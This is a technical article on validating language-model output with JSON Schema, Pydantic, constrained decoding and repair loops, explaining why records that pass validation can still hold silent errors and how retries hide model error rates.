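# Schema validation of language-model output: which errors it catches and which it hides

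## Schemas, validators and repair loops

Schema validation uses a program to check whether a language model's output has the form that another program needs. A language model produces text, while a database or an accounting system needs named fields with values of known types. Developers usually connect the two with a schema, which formally describes the fields, types and permitted values a record must have, and a validator, a program that accepts or rejects records by fixed rules. When the validator rejects a record, many systems return it to the model with the error message and request a new one.

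A validator usually has access only to the record. It can detect a missing date or a negative total, but it cannot check whether the date matches the one printed on the original document. A wrong or missing value in a record that passes every check is a silent error. Even if all of a company's records pass, it may still not know how often the model makes mistakes.

### An invoice and its schema

Suppose a small company receives invoices by email and uses a language model to enter them in its accounts. One invoice comes from a stationer in Dublin. It bears the date 04/03/2026, meaning 4 March, and lists paper for €120, toner for €90 and delivery for €15, with a total of €225. The correct record looks like this in JSON, a plain-text format in which programs exchange named values:

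```json
{
  "vendor": "Liffey Stationery",
  "date": "2026-03-04",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "line_items": [
    {"description": "Paper", "amount": 120.00},
    {"description": "Toner", "amount": 90.00},
    {"description": "Delivery", "amount": 15.00}
  ],
  "total": 225.00
}
```

The usual language for describing such records is JSON Schema. A schema in this language is itself a JSON document:

```json
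{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "vendor": {"type": "string"},
    "date": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^\\d{4}-\\d{2}-\\d{2}$"},
    "currency": {"type": "string", "enum": ["EUR", "GBP", "USD"]},
    "line_items": {
      "type": "array",
      "minItems": 1,
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "description": {"type": "string"},
          "amount": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0}
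        },
        "required": ["description", "amount"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    },
    "total": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0}
  },
  "required": ["vendor", "date", "currency", "line_items", "total"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keywords do the following work:

- `type` fixes the kind of value. The date must be text (a string) and the total a number.
- `required` lists the fields that must be present. A field outside this list is optional.
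- `enum`, an enumeration, gives the only values allowed, here three currency codes.
- `pattern` gives a template for text: four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, two digits. The impossible date 2026-99-99 fits it too.
- `minimum` sets the lower end of a range, and `minItems` demands at least one line.
- `additionalProperties: false` forbids fields that the schema does not name.

JSON Schema has a `format` keyword that can require a string to be a real calendar date, but a validator may ignore it. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026) treats the keyword mainly as a note to the reader and makes checking optional. That text is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. According to the project's website (JSON Schema, 2026), every earlier version was also a draft, and none became a formal standard.

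Some of these rules are guesses about what invoices look like, and they can cause false rejections, where the validator rejects a correct record. For example, this schema would reject a legitimate invoice that shows a discount as a line of −€10.

### Rules that compare fields

The total on this invoice should equal the sum of its lines, and JSON Schema has no keyword for that. Most of its keywords look at one value at a time, so that a validator can work, in the words of Dusseault and colleagues, "without I/O or querying data elsewhere in the same JSON instance". Developers write such rules in ordinary code instead. In Python they often use Pydantic, a library in which a class lists the fields and functions attached to the class add further rules:

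```python
import datetime
from typing import Literal
from pydantic import BaseModel, Field, model_validator

class LineItem(BaseModel):
    description: str
    amount: float = Field(ge=0)

class Invoice(BaseModel):
    vendor: str
    date: datetime.date
    currency: Literal["EUR", "GBP", "USD"]
    line_items: list[LineItem] = Field(min_length=1)
    total: float = Field(ge=0)

    @model_validator(mode="after")
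    def total_matches_lines(self):
        lines = sum(item.amount for item in self.line_items)
        if abs(lines - self.total) > 0.005:
            raise ValueError(
                f"total is {self.total:.2f}, lines sum to {lines:.2f}")
        return self
```

The last function is the sum rule. It allows a difference of half a cent because computers store many decimal fractions inexactly. The setting `mode="after"` makes it run only once the separate fields have passed. Pydantic's *Validators* explains this with the example of a password and its repetition. The rule suits this supplier, but if a supplier added VAT below the line items, correct records would fail unless the class had a tax field.

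No rule so far compares the record with the invoice itself. The draft standard doesn't allow this, because a JSON Schema keyword may accept or reject a record based only on the schema and the record. Python code has no such limit and could, for instance, look the vendor up in a list of known suppliers. But it needs a second source for each value it checks, and a company that already had the right date in another file would have little reason to ask a model to read it.

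### Six faulty invoices

The table shows six faulty versions of the Dublin record and the first check that rejects each one. The JSON parser, which turns the text into data, runs first, then the schema, then the sum rule.

| Fault | What the model returned | JSON parser | Schema | Sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken JSON | The text stops after the second line item | Rejects | Not reached | Not reached |
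| Number sent as text | `"total": "225.00"` | Passes | Rejects | Not reached |
| Missing field | No `currency` | Passes | Rejects | Not reached |
| Total does not add up | `"total": 252.00` | Passes | Passes | Rejects |
| Plausible but wrong date | `"date": "2026-04-03"` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Dropped line, total adjusted | No delivery line, `"total": 210.00` | Passes | Passes | Passes |

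The last two are silent errors. In the first, the model read 04/03 in the American order and turned 4 March into 3 April, which is an equally well-formed date. In the second, €120 and €90 add up to €210, so the record is internally consistent, but the company underpays by €15.

*How to Get Reliable Structured Data Out of an LLM* (Pawar, 2026) lists failures from a working tool that turns résumés into editable forms. Some outputs had the wrong structure. One was wrapped in a Markdown code fence (the row of backticks that marks a code block), and another had seven bullet points where the schema allowed five. A third output gave the end date 2024-12-31 for a job that the résumé marked as current, and the schema check accepted it. Pawar's users see each field on a screen and notice a wrong date within seconds, but no one reviews an invoice this way if it goes straight into the accounts.

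### Where a schema can act

The simplest way to use a schema is to paste it into the prompt and ask for only JSON. This does not guarantee that the output will match the schema. As Pawar points out, the instruction is only one influence on what the model writes next, and it competes with the model's training and the document the model is given.

A schema can also act during generation, through constrained decoding. A language model works in tokens, which are short strings of characters. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, give the constrained version as a short loop:

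1. From the schema and the text so far, the software works out which tokens could come next in a valid record. This list is the mask.
2. The model computes its scores as usual.
3. The software applies the mask, which removes every token that would break the schema.
4. It picks a token from those that remain, adds it to the text and starts again, until it picks the token that marks the end.

After `"currency": "`, for example, the mask allows only tokens that begin or complete EUR, GBP or USD. After `"total": `, it blocks quotation marks, so the model cannot write the number as text. It also prevents the model from closing the record while a required field is missing. A completed output is therefore guaranteed to satisfy every schema rule that the software supports. The mask still allows the wrong date, because it fits the same pattern as the correct one. Researchers disagree on whether blocking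 tokens makes the values better or worse.

Most tools support only part of the JSON Schema language. An article on the JSON Schema website by .txt, a company that sells constrained decoding, explains that some rules require the software to track more of the earlier output than others (JSON Schema, 2025). A fixed list of values requires little memory, while nested brackets require the software to track depth. To enforce a rule that all items in a list differ, it must store every earlier item. It must do all this within microseconds at each token. Geng and colleagues ran six frameworks on nearly 10,000 real schemas and found that the best supported twice as many as the worst. The commercial services mostly covered the fewest schemas, but they produced valid output very reliably for those they accepted.

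A decoder could in principle also enforce a sum rule during generation. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a research decoder that enforces rules about meaning. Its example task is to write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Once the model has written `1+2`, the decoder blocks a plus sign, since that would leave the even number 2 in the sum, but it allows another digit, because `1+221` is still possible. Such a decoder might prevent the invoice total of 252, but it would not restore a dropped delivery line.

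In most pipelines, therefore, the validator can check rules that span several fields only once the text is complete. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, gives this as one reason developers keep validating and retrying even where they constrain decoding. Another is that a pipeline that has to run on several vendors' models cannot rely on all of them to support the same features.

### The repair loop

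A repair loop is a procedure that sends a rejected output back to the model with the error message, up to a fixed number of times. In pseudocode:

```
extract(document, schema, rules, max_retries = 3):
    messages = [instructions, schema, document]
    for attempt in 0 .. max_retries:
        output = model(messages)
        errors = check(output, schema, rules)
        save(document, attempt, output, errors)
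        if errors is empty:
            return output
        messages = messages + [output, errors]
    return FAILED
```

Verma used a limit of three retries, which makes four attempts in all. Without a limit, a document that the model can never fit to the schema would keep the loop running and adding to the bill. If the last retry fails, the document goes to a person or to a list of failures.

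The function `check` runs the parser, the schema and the sum rule in that order and stops at the first layer that fails, so the error message describes only the first failure. If the model leaves out the currency and also gets the total wrong, the first message covers only the missing currency, and the wrong total doesn't show up until the next attempt.

Now suppose the model drops the delivery line but copies the printed total. The sum rule rejects the record with the message "total is 225.00, lines sum to 210.00". The model can satisfy the rule by restoring the delivery line or changing the total to 210. Both answers pass, but the second turns an error that the validator caught into one that no check can detect. The message does not identify which side is wrong, so a model that no longer consults the document has no basis for choosing the correct repair.

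A repair loop also creates two pass rates. First-attempt validity is the share of outputs that pass the validator before any repair or retry. The final pass rate is the share of items with a valid output after all repairs and retries. If 80 of 100 invoices pass at once and 19 more pass after a retry, first-attempt validity is 80% and the final pass rate is 99%. Outputs with silent errors count as passes in both rates. First-attempt validity can also be low because the instructions are incomplete. One rule in Verma's pipeline appeared nowhere in the prompt, so the model could learn of it only from an error message.

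### Four treatments and the traces they leave

A pipeline can reject a faulty output, coerce it, clean it up or have the model regenerate it. This choice determines what anyone can later find out about the model.

Rejection produces the most complete evidence of an error. Pydantic raises an error that names the field, the rule and the offending value. If a field contains text instead of a whole number, the message reads "Input should be a valid integer", followed by the text. The pipeline still has to store that message, and a developer who omits this step may keep no record of the failure. Pydantic's documentation includes a wrapper of a few lines that logs the rejected data before passing the error on.

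Coercion means converting a value to the expected type and accepting it. Pydantic's *Strict Mode* explains that the library does this by default, so it reads the text "42" as the number 42 and raises no error unless the developer turns on strict mode. With the class shown earlier, the second fault in the table would pass, and the accounts would receive the correct number, 225. Pydantic's *Conversion Table* lists other cases, such as "yes", "on" and "1", which all become true. Coercion is often harmless to the data, but it makes the count of failures too low, because the log doesn't record that the model broke the schema.

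Default values are more dangerous. If a developer declares EUR as the default currency, Pydantic fills it in whenever the model leaves the field out. The third fault then also passes validation, and an invoice in pounds is recorded in euros.

Clean-up changes the text or values by rule before accepting them. One example in Pydantic's documentation catches the error for an overlong text and cuts the text to five letters, so "abcdef" becomes "abcde" without any message. Another common routine strips the code fence around the JSON. Verma examined 681 fenced outputs and found that only 48.0% passed validation once the fence was removed. The rest broke another rule, most often a length limit, that did not appear in the original parse error, so counting every stripped fence as a repair would have been wrong for more than half of the outputs.

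The repair loop regenerates the output. Each retry adds a model call to the bill and the usage figures, but the accepted record doesn't show it. If the pipeline saves only the final record, an invoice that took three retries looks the same as one that passed at once. The `save` line in the pseudocode therefore stores the untouched output of every attempt, before any coercion or clean-up, together with the errors.

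### From free text to structured-output modes

Developers first handled all this themselves, by asking for JSON in the prompt and writing code to find it in the reply. The GDELT Project, which analyses world news, began this way with Google's Gemini models. Its *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output* reports that up to half of the JSON objects were invalid with some prompts, and that a growing library of cleaning routines could not keep up. After the project switched to Gemini's structured-output mode, the JSON was nearly flawless in form.

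OpenAI first offered JSON mode, which is meant to ensure only that the output parses as JSON, not that it contains particular fields. In August 2024 it added Structured Outputs, which constrains the output to a given schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that, in the company's own test on complex schemas, the new model with this feature followed the schema 100% of the time, against less than 40% for a model from 2023. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders, who called the remaining failures rarer but more catastrophic, because a confused model could keep writing technically valid output without ever closing the record, until it reached the length limit. Anthropic followed with a public beta in November 2025, described in an earlier version of its *Structured outputs*, and now offers the feature generally.

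The current documentation of the three vendors differs in detail, and the invoice schema brings the differences out.

| Rule for the invoice | OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* | Anthropic's *Structured outputs* | Google's *Structured outputs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types and required fields | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Currency from a list (`enum`) | Supported | Supported, except for capital letters | Supported |
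| Date template (`pattern`) | Supported | Supported for simple patterns | Not listed; `format` is |
| No negative amounts (`minimum`) | Supported | Not supported | Supported |
| At least one line (`minItems`) | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Total equals sum of lines | No keyword | No keyword | No keyword |

Anthropic's API rejects schemas that use the `minimum` keyword. Most of the company's software libraries therefore remove the keyword and write the rule into the field's description, which the model isn't forced to follow. Some library functions then check the finished record against the original rule, but others do not. TypeScript developers can choose between one function that checks and one that doesn't, and with the second, a total of −225 would pass.

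OpenAI and Anthropic both document cases in which output can break even the supported rules. A model that refuses a request for safety reasons writes its refusal in place of the record, and an output that reaches the length limit is cut off partway. Pawar says JSON mode ends truncation, but OpenAI tells developers to check for it in that mode too. Anthropic also warns that the model may return a listed value with different capitalisation, without an error or any other signal.

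Required fields can lead a model to invent content. OpenAI requires every field in the schema to be marked as required, though the schema may allow `null` in place of a value. If it does not, the model has to write something. In Anthropic's invoice example, the schema requires a customer name, but the source text contains only an invoice number, a date and a total. Any string the model writes for the name, whether blank or invented, will be schema-valid. OpenAI warns that a model trying to fit the schema can hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling the model in the prompt what to return in such cases.

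The vendors do not promise that the values are true. OpenAI advertises that developers no longer need to validate or retry badly formatted responses, but says on the same page that Structured Outputs "can still contain mistakes". Google tells developers to "always validate values" in their own application and to prepare for outputs that fit the schema but are wrong in meaning.

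## What a pass says about the error rate: the theoretical argument

Suppose the company processes 1,000 invoices and its validator rejects 78 of the model's first outputs. The number of wrong outputs may be higher or lower than 78, because some rejected records may be correct but break an overly strict rule, and some of the 922 accepted records may have a misread date or a missing line. To estimate errors from rejections, the company also needs to know how often its validator rejects correct records and accepts wrong ones. Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones.

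### The validator as a diagnostic test

The calculation uses three rates:

- The model error rate *e* is the share of the model's first outputs that are wrong in form or content.
- The sensitivity *s* is the share of wrong records that the validator rejects.
- The false-rejection rate *f* is the share of correct records that the validator rejects.

The wrong records that the validator catches make up a share s·e of all outputs. The correct records that it rejects by mistake make up f·(1 − e). Added together, they give the rejection rate *r*:

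```
r = s·e + f·(1 − e)
```

Solving for the error rate gives

```
e = (r − f) / (s − f)
```

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) credit it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and derive it the same way for a disease test. A positive test corresponds to a rejection, and the test's specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, corresponds to 1 − f.

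If the company's validator catches 60% of wrong records and rejects 2% of correct ones, then e = (0.078 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.10. The model got 100 invoices wrong. The validator caught 60 of them and also rejected 18 correct records. Of the 922 it accepted, 40 are wrong, or 4.3%. In general, the error rate among accepted records is (1 − s)·e / (1 − r), which follows from the formula for a negative test result in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*.

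The answer depends heavily on the sensitivity. Here is the same rejection rate of 7.8%, with f still at 2%, under four assumptions about *s*:

| Sensitivity | Model error rate | Error rate among accepted records |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 70.8% |

A company that knows only its rejection rate cannot tell which row it is in.

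The estimator fails when s equals f, because the validator then rejects wrong and correct records equally often and the rejection rate stays the same whatever the error rate is. Edwards and colleagues also point out that some assumed values give impossible answers. If r is below f, for example, the estimated error rate is negative, which can mean that the assumed rates do not fit the data. The estimate can also be imprecise. In their worked example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the study that measured the test's specificity had only 32 participants without HIV.

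The three rates also depend on what counts as a correct record. Verma asked models for an identifier that had to begin with a letter. One entity's name was a street address, and a GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue`, which matches the name but breaks the rule. Rejecting that identifier catches an error if the rule is part of the task, but is a false rejection if only the content matters. The equation holds under either definition, provided that e, s and f all use the same one.

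### When the validator rejects nothing

Now suppose that all 1,000 records pass. Then r = 0, and since neither term in the equation can be negative, s·e must be 0 as well. Either the model made no errors, or the validator cannot see the errors it made. Both cases leave the same log of 1,000 passes. (A finite batch adds some sampling error, so zero rejections are also compatible with a small positive r.)

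The second case is possible even if the validator has caught errors before, because sensitivity is an average over the kinds of error a model makes and changes when the errors change. Suppose that 60 of the 100 wrong invoices were malformed and 40 had a misread date or a dropped line. The validator rejects all of the first group and none of the second, so s = 0.60. Then the company turns on constrained decoding, which blocks the malformed outputs. The model error rate falls from 10% to 4% if every blocked output becomes a correct record, but stays at 10% if every one becomes a valid record with a wrong value. Either way, the validator catches none of the remaining errors, so s is 0 and the log shows no rejected errors.

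False rejections can go unlogged in the same way. If a decoder enforces the schema's ban on negative amounts, it blocks the minus sign of a −€10 discount. The model then has to leave out the discount or give it a wrong value, and the record passes validation.

Changing the model can also change the sensitivity. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured this on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with short tests, using a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the short tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The sensitivity of the short tests therefore ranged from 98.5% down to 69%.

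An old sensitivity figure can therefore mislead a company that upgrades its model. Suppose the new model's true error rate is 10%, and the validator catches 69% of the errors and rejects no correct records. It then rejects 6.9% of all records. Using the old sensitivity of 98.5%, the company would estimate a model error rate of 7% and conclude that 0.1% of accepted records are wrong, when the true share is 3.3%.

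A second check raises the sensitivity only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine slightly increased the share of wrong answers accepted, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same vote cut that share by a quarter. Running a fixed schema twice adds nothing, because the result is the same both times.

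### What retries change

So far each invoice has had one attempt. A repair loop allows up to K more. Assume for now that the attempts are independent, like repeated rolls of one die, and that each has three possible outcomes:

- With probability *c*, the output is correct and the validator accepts it.
- With probability *w*, the output is wrong and the validator accepts it.
- With probability *i*, the validator rejects the output.

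The three probabilities add up to 1. An invoice ends without a valid record only if the validator rejects all K + 1 attempts, so

```
final pass rate = 1 − i^(K+1)
```

The loop delivers a wrong record if the first attempt is valid but wrong, or if the first attempt is invalid and the next one is valid but wrong, and so on:

```
P(wrong record delivered)   = w·(1 + i + i² + … + i^K)
P(correct record delivered) = c·(1 + i + i² + … + i^K)
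```

The bracket is the same in both lines. It cancels out when we work out the share of accepted records that are wrong:

```
delivered error rate = w / (c + w)
```

K has dropped out, so under independence, more retries raise the final pass rate as close to 100% as the company likes but do not change the delivered error rate.

Two made-up models with three retries show the difference. We assume the validator makes no false rejections, so the model error rate is w + i.

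| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (*c*) | 90% | 50% |
| Valid but wrong (*w*) | 5% | 10% |
| Invalid (*i*) | 5% | 40% |
| Model error rate | 10% | 50% |
| First-attempt validity | 95% | 60% |
| Final pass rate | 99.999% | 97.4% |
| Delivered error rate | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| Average calls per invoice | 1.05 | 1.62 |

The final pass rates differ by less than three points, although B makes five times as many errors on its first attempts and the share of wrong records among those it delivers is about three times as large. Ranking models by pass rate can even put them in the wrong order. A model that always writes valid records but gets 40% of them wrong would rank above both A and B, with a pass rate of 100%.

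For B, the share of invoices in each final state changes with the number of retries as follows:

| Retries | Correct record | Wrong record | No record | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 14.0% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 15.6% | 6.4% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 81.2% | 16.2% | 2.6% | 16.7% |

The retries raise the share of invoices with a correct record from 50% to 81%, but they also raise the share with a silent error from 10% to 16%. Before the retries, the company knew that 40% of its invoices had failed and could give them to a person. Afterwards, some of these invoices have a wrong record and no warning.

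*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument about computer programs. It argues that generating programs until one passes a set of tests cannot reduce the chance that an accepted program is wrong, so this chance limits accuracy. Researchers had hoped the method would let a weak model match a strong one. In the invoice example, 83.3% of B's accepted records are correct, while A gets 90% right on its first attempt with no validator, so B cannot match A however many retries the company pays for. On HumanEval and a similar benchmark, several weaker models likewise fell below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

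They found that among programs that pass, a larger share of the weaker models' are wrong. This can be true even though Iyengar found that the tests miss a larger share of strong models' errors, because strong models make far fewer errors. Suppose a weak model gets 200 of 1,000 programs right and the tests accept 1.5% of its 800 wrong ones. Then 12 of its 212 accepted programs are wrong, or 5.7%. If a strong model gets 900 right and the tests accept 31% of its 100 wrong ones, 31 of its 931 accepted programs are wrong, or 3.3%.

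Later work has confirmed the ceiling for other kinds of checks. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used language models as verifiers and defined "verifier gain" as the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of the model's unfiltered answers. This is the most that resampling can add to accuracy, however many attempts are allowed. The validator's gain is 4.7 points for model A and 33.3 points for model B. In tests on 144 pairs of models, where one model retried each problem until the other accepted an answer, verifier gain predicted the real improvement better with ten attempts than with three, as expected of a limit. Iyengar derives the formula above, in which the success rate is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct.

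### Hard items and later attempts

Real attempts at the same item are not independent. Some invoices are harder than others, and a model that fails on a blurred scan will probably fail on it again.

Suppose that half of B's invoices are clean and half are poor scans. On a clean invoice, each attempt is correct with probability 0.90, valid but wrong with probability 0.05 and invalid with probability 0.05. On a poor scan, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75. The averages for B's first attempts are still 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. But after three retries, the final pass rate is 84.2% instead of 97.4%, and the delivered error rate is 27.5% instead of 16.7%.

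A rejection is evidence that the invoice is a poor scan. Most clean invoices pass on the first attempt, so the retries are mainly on poor scans, where records that pass validation are wrong more often than right. Among accepted records, 16.7% are wrong on the first attempt, 49% on the second and 59% on the third. If the pipeline stores the number of attempts with each record, reviewers can therefore focus on the records most likely to be wrong.

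Stroebl and colleagues saw this pattern on HumanEval, where the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. They fitted a simple model to the results of Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and Llama gets them right 87% of the time, while the rest are hard and it gets them right 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Under these assumptions, 16% of programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% of those accepted on the second.

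Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had people recheck mathematics solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. Where two attempts were enough to get an acceptance, 28% of the accepted solutions were faulty, compared with 35% for problems that needed three or four attempts and 49% for those that needed five to eight. Some of the faulty solutions may have reached the right answer through bad reasoning, which would not matter on an invoice, so the rise in the fault rate is more informative than its level.

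Forecasts of success are also too optimistic when they ignore differences in difficulty between problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. Iyengar calculates 61% from the measured solve rates. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

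On very hard items, most of the answers that even a good validator accepts are wrong. Suppose the model is right 2% of the time, and the validator accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 20 correct answers and 49 wrong ones. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. With a reliable verifier, using a related model's past results to choose the next problem raised the share of the hardest problems solved from 14% to 27%. The gain almost disappeared when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers.

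How many retries are worthwhile depends on how much harm a silent error does. Ignoring the price of the calls, a retry is worthwhile if the chance of a correct record times its value exceeds the chance of a wrong record times its harm. With independent attempts, B produces five correct records for every wrong one, so a retry is worthwhile as long as the harm from a silent error is less than five times the value of a correct record. On the poor scans, the harm must be less than two thirds of that value. Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on HumanEval for four models. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best limit was never more than five attempts, even with free computing, and when the harm was great enough, the best limit was zero.

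False rejections are also unevenly distributed. A correct record of an invoice with a −€10 discount always breaks the schema. For this invoice c is 0, so the delivered error rate w / (c + w) is 100%. The loop rejects every correct record and accepts the first wrong one that fits. *VerifierBench* (2026) found this kind of clustering among checking programs written by language models. Between 88% and 96% of all false rejections came from programs that rejected every test case for their task, good or bad, so retrying cannot help on those tasks.

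### Error messages and later attempts

Independence also fails because the loop changes the prompt between attempts. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) notes that at temperature zero, the setting that removes randomness from the choice of tokens, a model gives the same reply to the same input, so retrying with an unchanged prompt might achieve nothing. The loop adds the error message to make the next attempt different, so the second attempt has its own probabilities of being correct, wrong or invalid.

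These new probabilities can lower or raise the share of accepted records that are wrong without changing the pass rate. B fails on 40% of its first attempts. Suppose that, after reading the message, it produces a correct record 80% of the time, a valid but wrong one 10% of the time and an invalid one 10% of the time. With one retry, 96% of invoices pass and 14.6% of the accepted records are wrong. Now suppose the message instead leads B to make any change that removes the error, such as lowering the total to match an incomplete list of lines. It then produces a correct record 40% of the time, a valid but wrong one 50% of the time and an invalid one 10% of the time. The pass rate is still 96%, but 31.3% of the accepted records are wrong.

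The content of the message has a large effect in practice. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026), models planned moves in 50 small text games, with up to four calls per game. A Qwen model won 14 games when the validator returned only its raw error and 36 when it also returned the error's location, the rejected move and a list of permitted moves. In a smaller test with raw errors, raising the limit from four calls to eight won no more games. A retry may therefore add less than the independent model predicts when the message contains no new information, and more when it contains good information.

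A message that lists acceptable answers also changes what a pass measures. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a validator for translations of ordinary text into logical formulas. When the validator showed the model the readings it would accept, 62.6% of 500 rejected translations passed within three repair attempts, far more than with diagnostic messages alone. The paper acknowledges that this setup does not isolate the model's ability to correct errors on its own.

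A silent error triggers none of these messages. Ray and Goyal also gave the Qwen model 15 programming tasks with one visible test each. All 15 first answers passed, so the loop never ran, even though one answer was wrong.

### Delivered errors and model errors

A company that uses the whole pipeline may not care how often the model errs on its first attempt, because it pays suppliers based on the records that reach its accounts. If the validator and retries turn a weak model into a good enough system, the company has what it wanted, and a test with the validator off would measure a system that nobody uses. This is a good reply to the argument so far. The delivered error rate, obtained by testing with the validator on, is the right measure of whether the company can rely on its records.

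Even with this reply, the pass rate does not give the delivered error rate. To find that, someone has to compare a sample of accepted records with the invoices. The company should also count the invoices that yield no accepted record, since a stricter validator can lower the delivered error rate by rejecting more records and leaving more work for people.

Other decisions require the model error rate, ideally split into invalid outputs and valid but wrong ones. The clearest example is whether to remove or relax the validator. Without it, 10% of A's outputs and half of B's would reach the accounts with errors, although some of the malformed ones would probably stop the accounting software and be noticed. The delivered error rates of 5.3% and 16.7% don't show how much worse B would become.

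Choosing a model is similar. If the company will run both candidates in exactly this pipeline, it can compare their delivered error rates, failures and bills. If it wants to know which model reads invoices better, or plans to use the model with other checks, it needs the first outputs. It also needs them to set a budget, because B requires 1.62 calls per invoice and A requires 1.05, and each repair call also includes the rejected output and the error message. This extra cost depends on i, which is almost impossible to infer from the final pass rate.

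Changed inputs can raise either part of the error rate, the invalid outputs (i) or the valid but wrong ones (w). A fall in first-attempt validity would reveal a rise in i, but retries can hide it. The same arithmetic applies to failed calls to a model provider. In a hypothetical example from tianpan.co's *The Retry Budget That Hid Your Provider's Actual Error Rate*, first-attempt success falls from 99% to 95% over six weeks, while the success rate after up to five attempts stays above 99.99%. If a new supplier uses a date format that the model misreads, correct outputs (c) fall and w rises by the same amount, while i does not change. The pass rates on the first attempt and after retries then stay constant, and only a comparison with the invoices shows the change.

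### Tolerant receivers

Engineers had a version of this debate long before language models. The early internet followed the robustness principle, "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept", so a program that received a slightly faulty message was supposed to cope with it. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), an Internet Architecture Board document, argues that this tolerance does harm over time. It objects to silently accepting input that breaks the specification, though it does not dispute that programs should survive faults and attacks.

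Thomson and Schinazi argue that when a receiver tolerates a fault, the sender's developer gets no complaint and has no reason to fix it. The faulty program spreads, and new programs must tolerate the same fault to communicate with it. Eventually the fault becomes a de facto part of the standard. Strict receivers reverse this process, because a developer whose program fails at once will find the problem quickly. Thomson and Schinazi therefore recommend explicit error messages that reach someone who can fix the cause.

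A pipeline that coerces values, fills in defaults or silently cleans up output is a tolerant receiver in this sense. A repair loop is a less obvious case. It rejects the faulty record and returns a detailed message, as Thomson and Schinazi advise, but the message goes to the model. As Verma puts it, the pipeline can call such a component again but cannot correct it. The retry repairs one invoice, and the next can trigger the same fault. A lasting fix would have to come from the developer, who controls the prompt and the schema, or the vendor, who trains the model. If the loop discards its error messages after a successful retry, neither learns of the fault.

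The parallel has limits. Thomson and Schinazi draw on experience with protocols that many independent organisations implement, and much of the harm they describe comes from those organisations copying one another's workarounds. A company with one model and one validator does not have that problem. Thomson and Schinazi also restrict their advice to software that someone can update, and the Board's approval was "broad but not unanimous" because of doubts about how widely the advice applies. A strict pipeline can also repair records, delivering the repaired version to the accounts while still reporting the original fault to the developer.

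## Experiments on repair loops: first attempts and final pass rates

In published experiments, repair loops consistently turn most rejected outputs into accepted ones, usually with one to three extra model calls. Fewer experiments test whether the accepted outputs are correct. In those that do, repair fixes errors in form more easily than errors in content, and it can damage outputs that were right.

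### Clinical records

A badly written code can lead a billing system to reject a medical claim. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, tested whether a repair loop could prevent this. Shen wrote 320 patient cases from ten specialties, based on clinical guidelines and textbooks. For each case, three small open models each had to produce a record with a diagnosis code, a procedure code, a drug's dosage unit and frequency, and a few other fields. The prompt contained the schema and two examples of correct output, and the loop allowed up to three repairs.

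| Model | Valid at first | After one repair | After two | After three | Never valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 293 | 313 | 318 | 318 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 275 | 306 | 315 | 315 | 5 |
| Gemma2 9B | 286 | 312 | 317 | 317 | 3 |
| All 960 records | 854 (89.0%) | 931 (97.0%) | 950 (99.0%) | 950 (99.0%) | 10 |

The repair loop worked well. It cut the number of records a person would have to fix from 106 to 10, and needed an average of only 1.11 to 1.20 calls per case.

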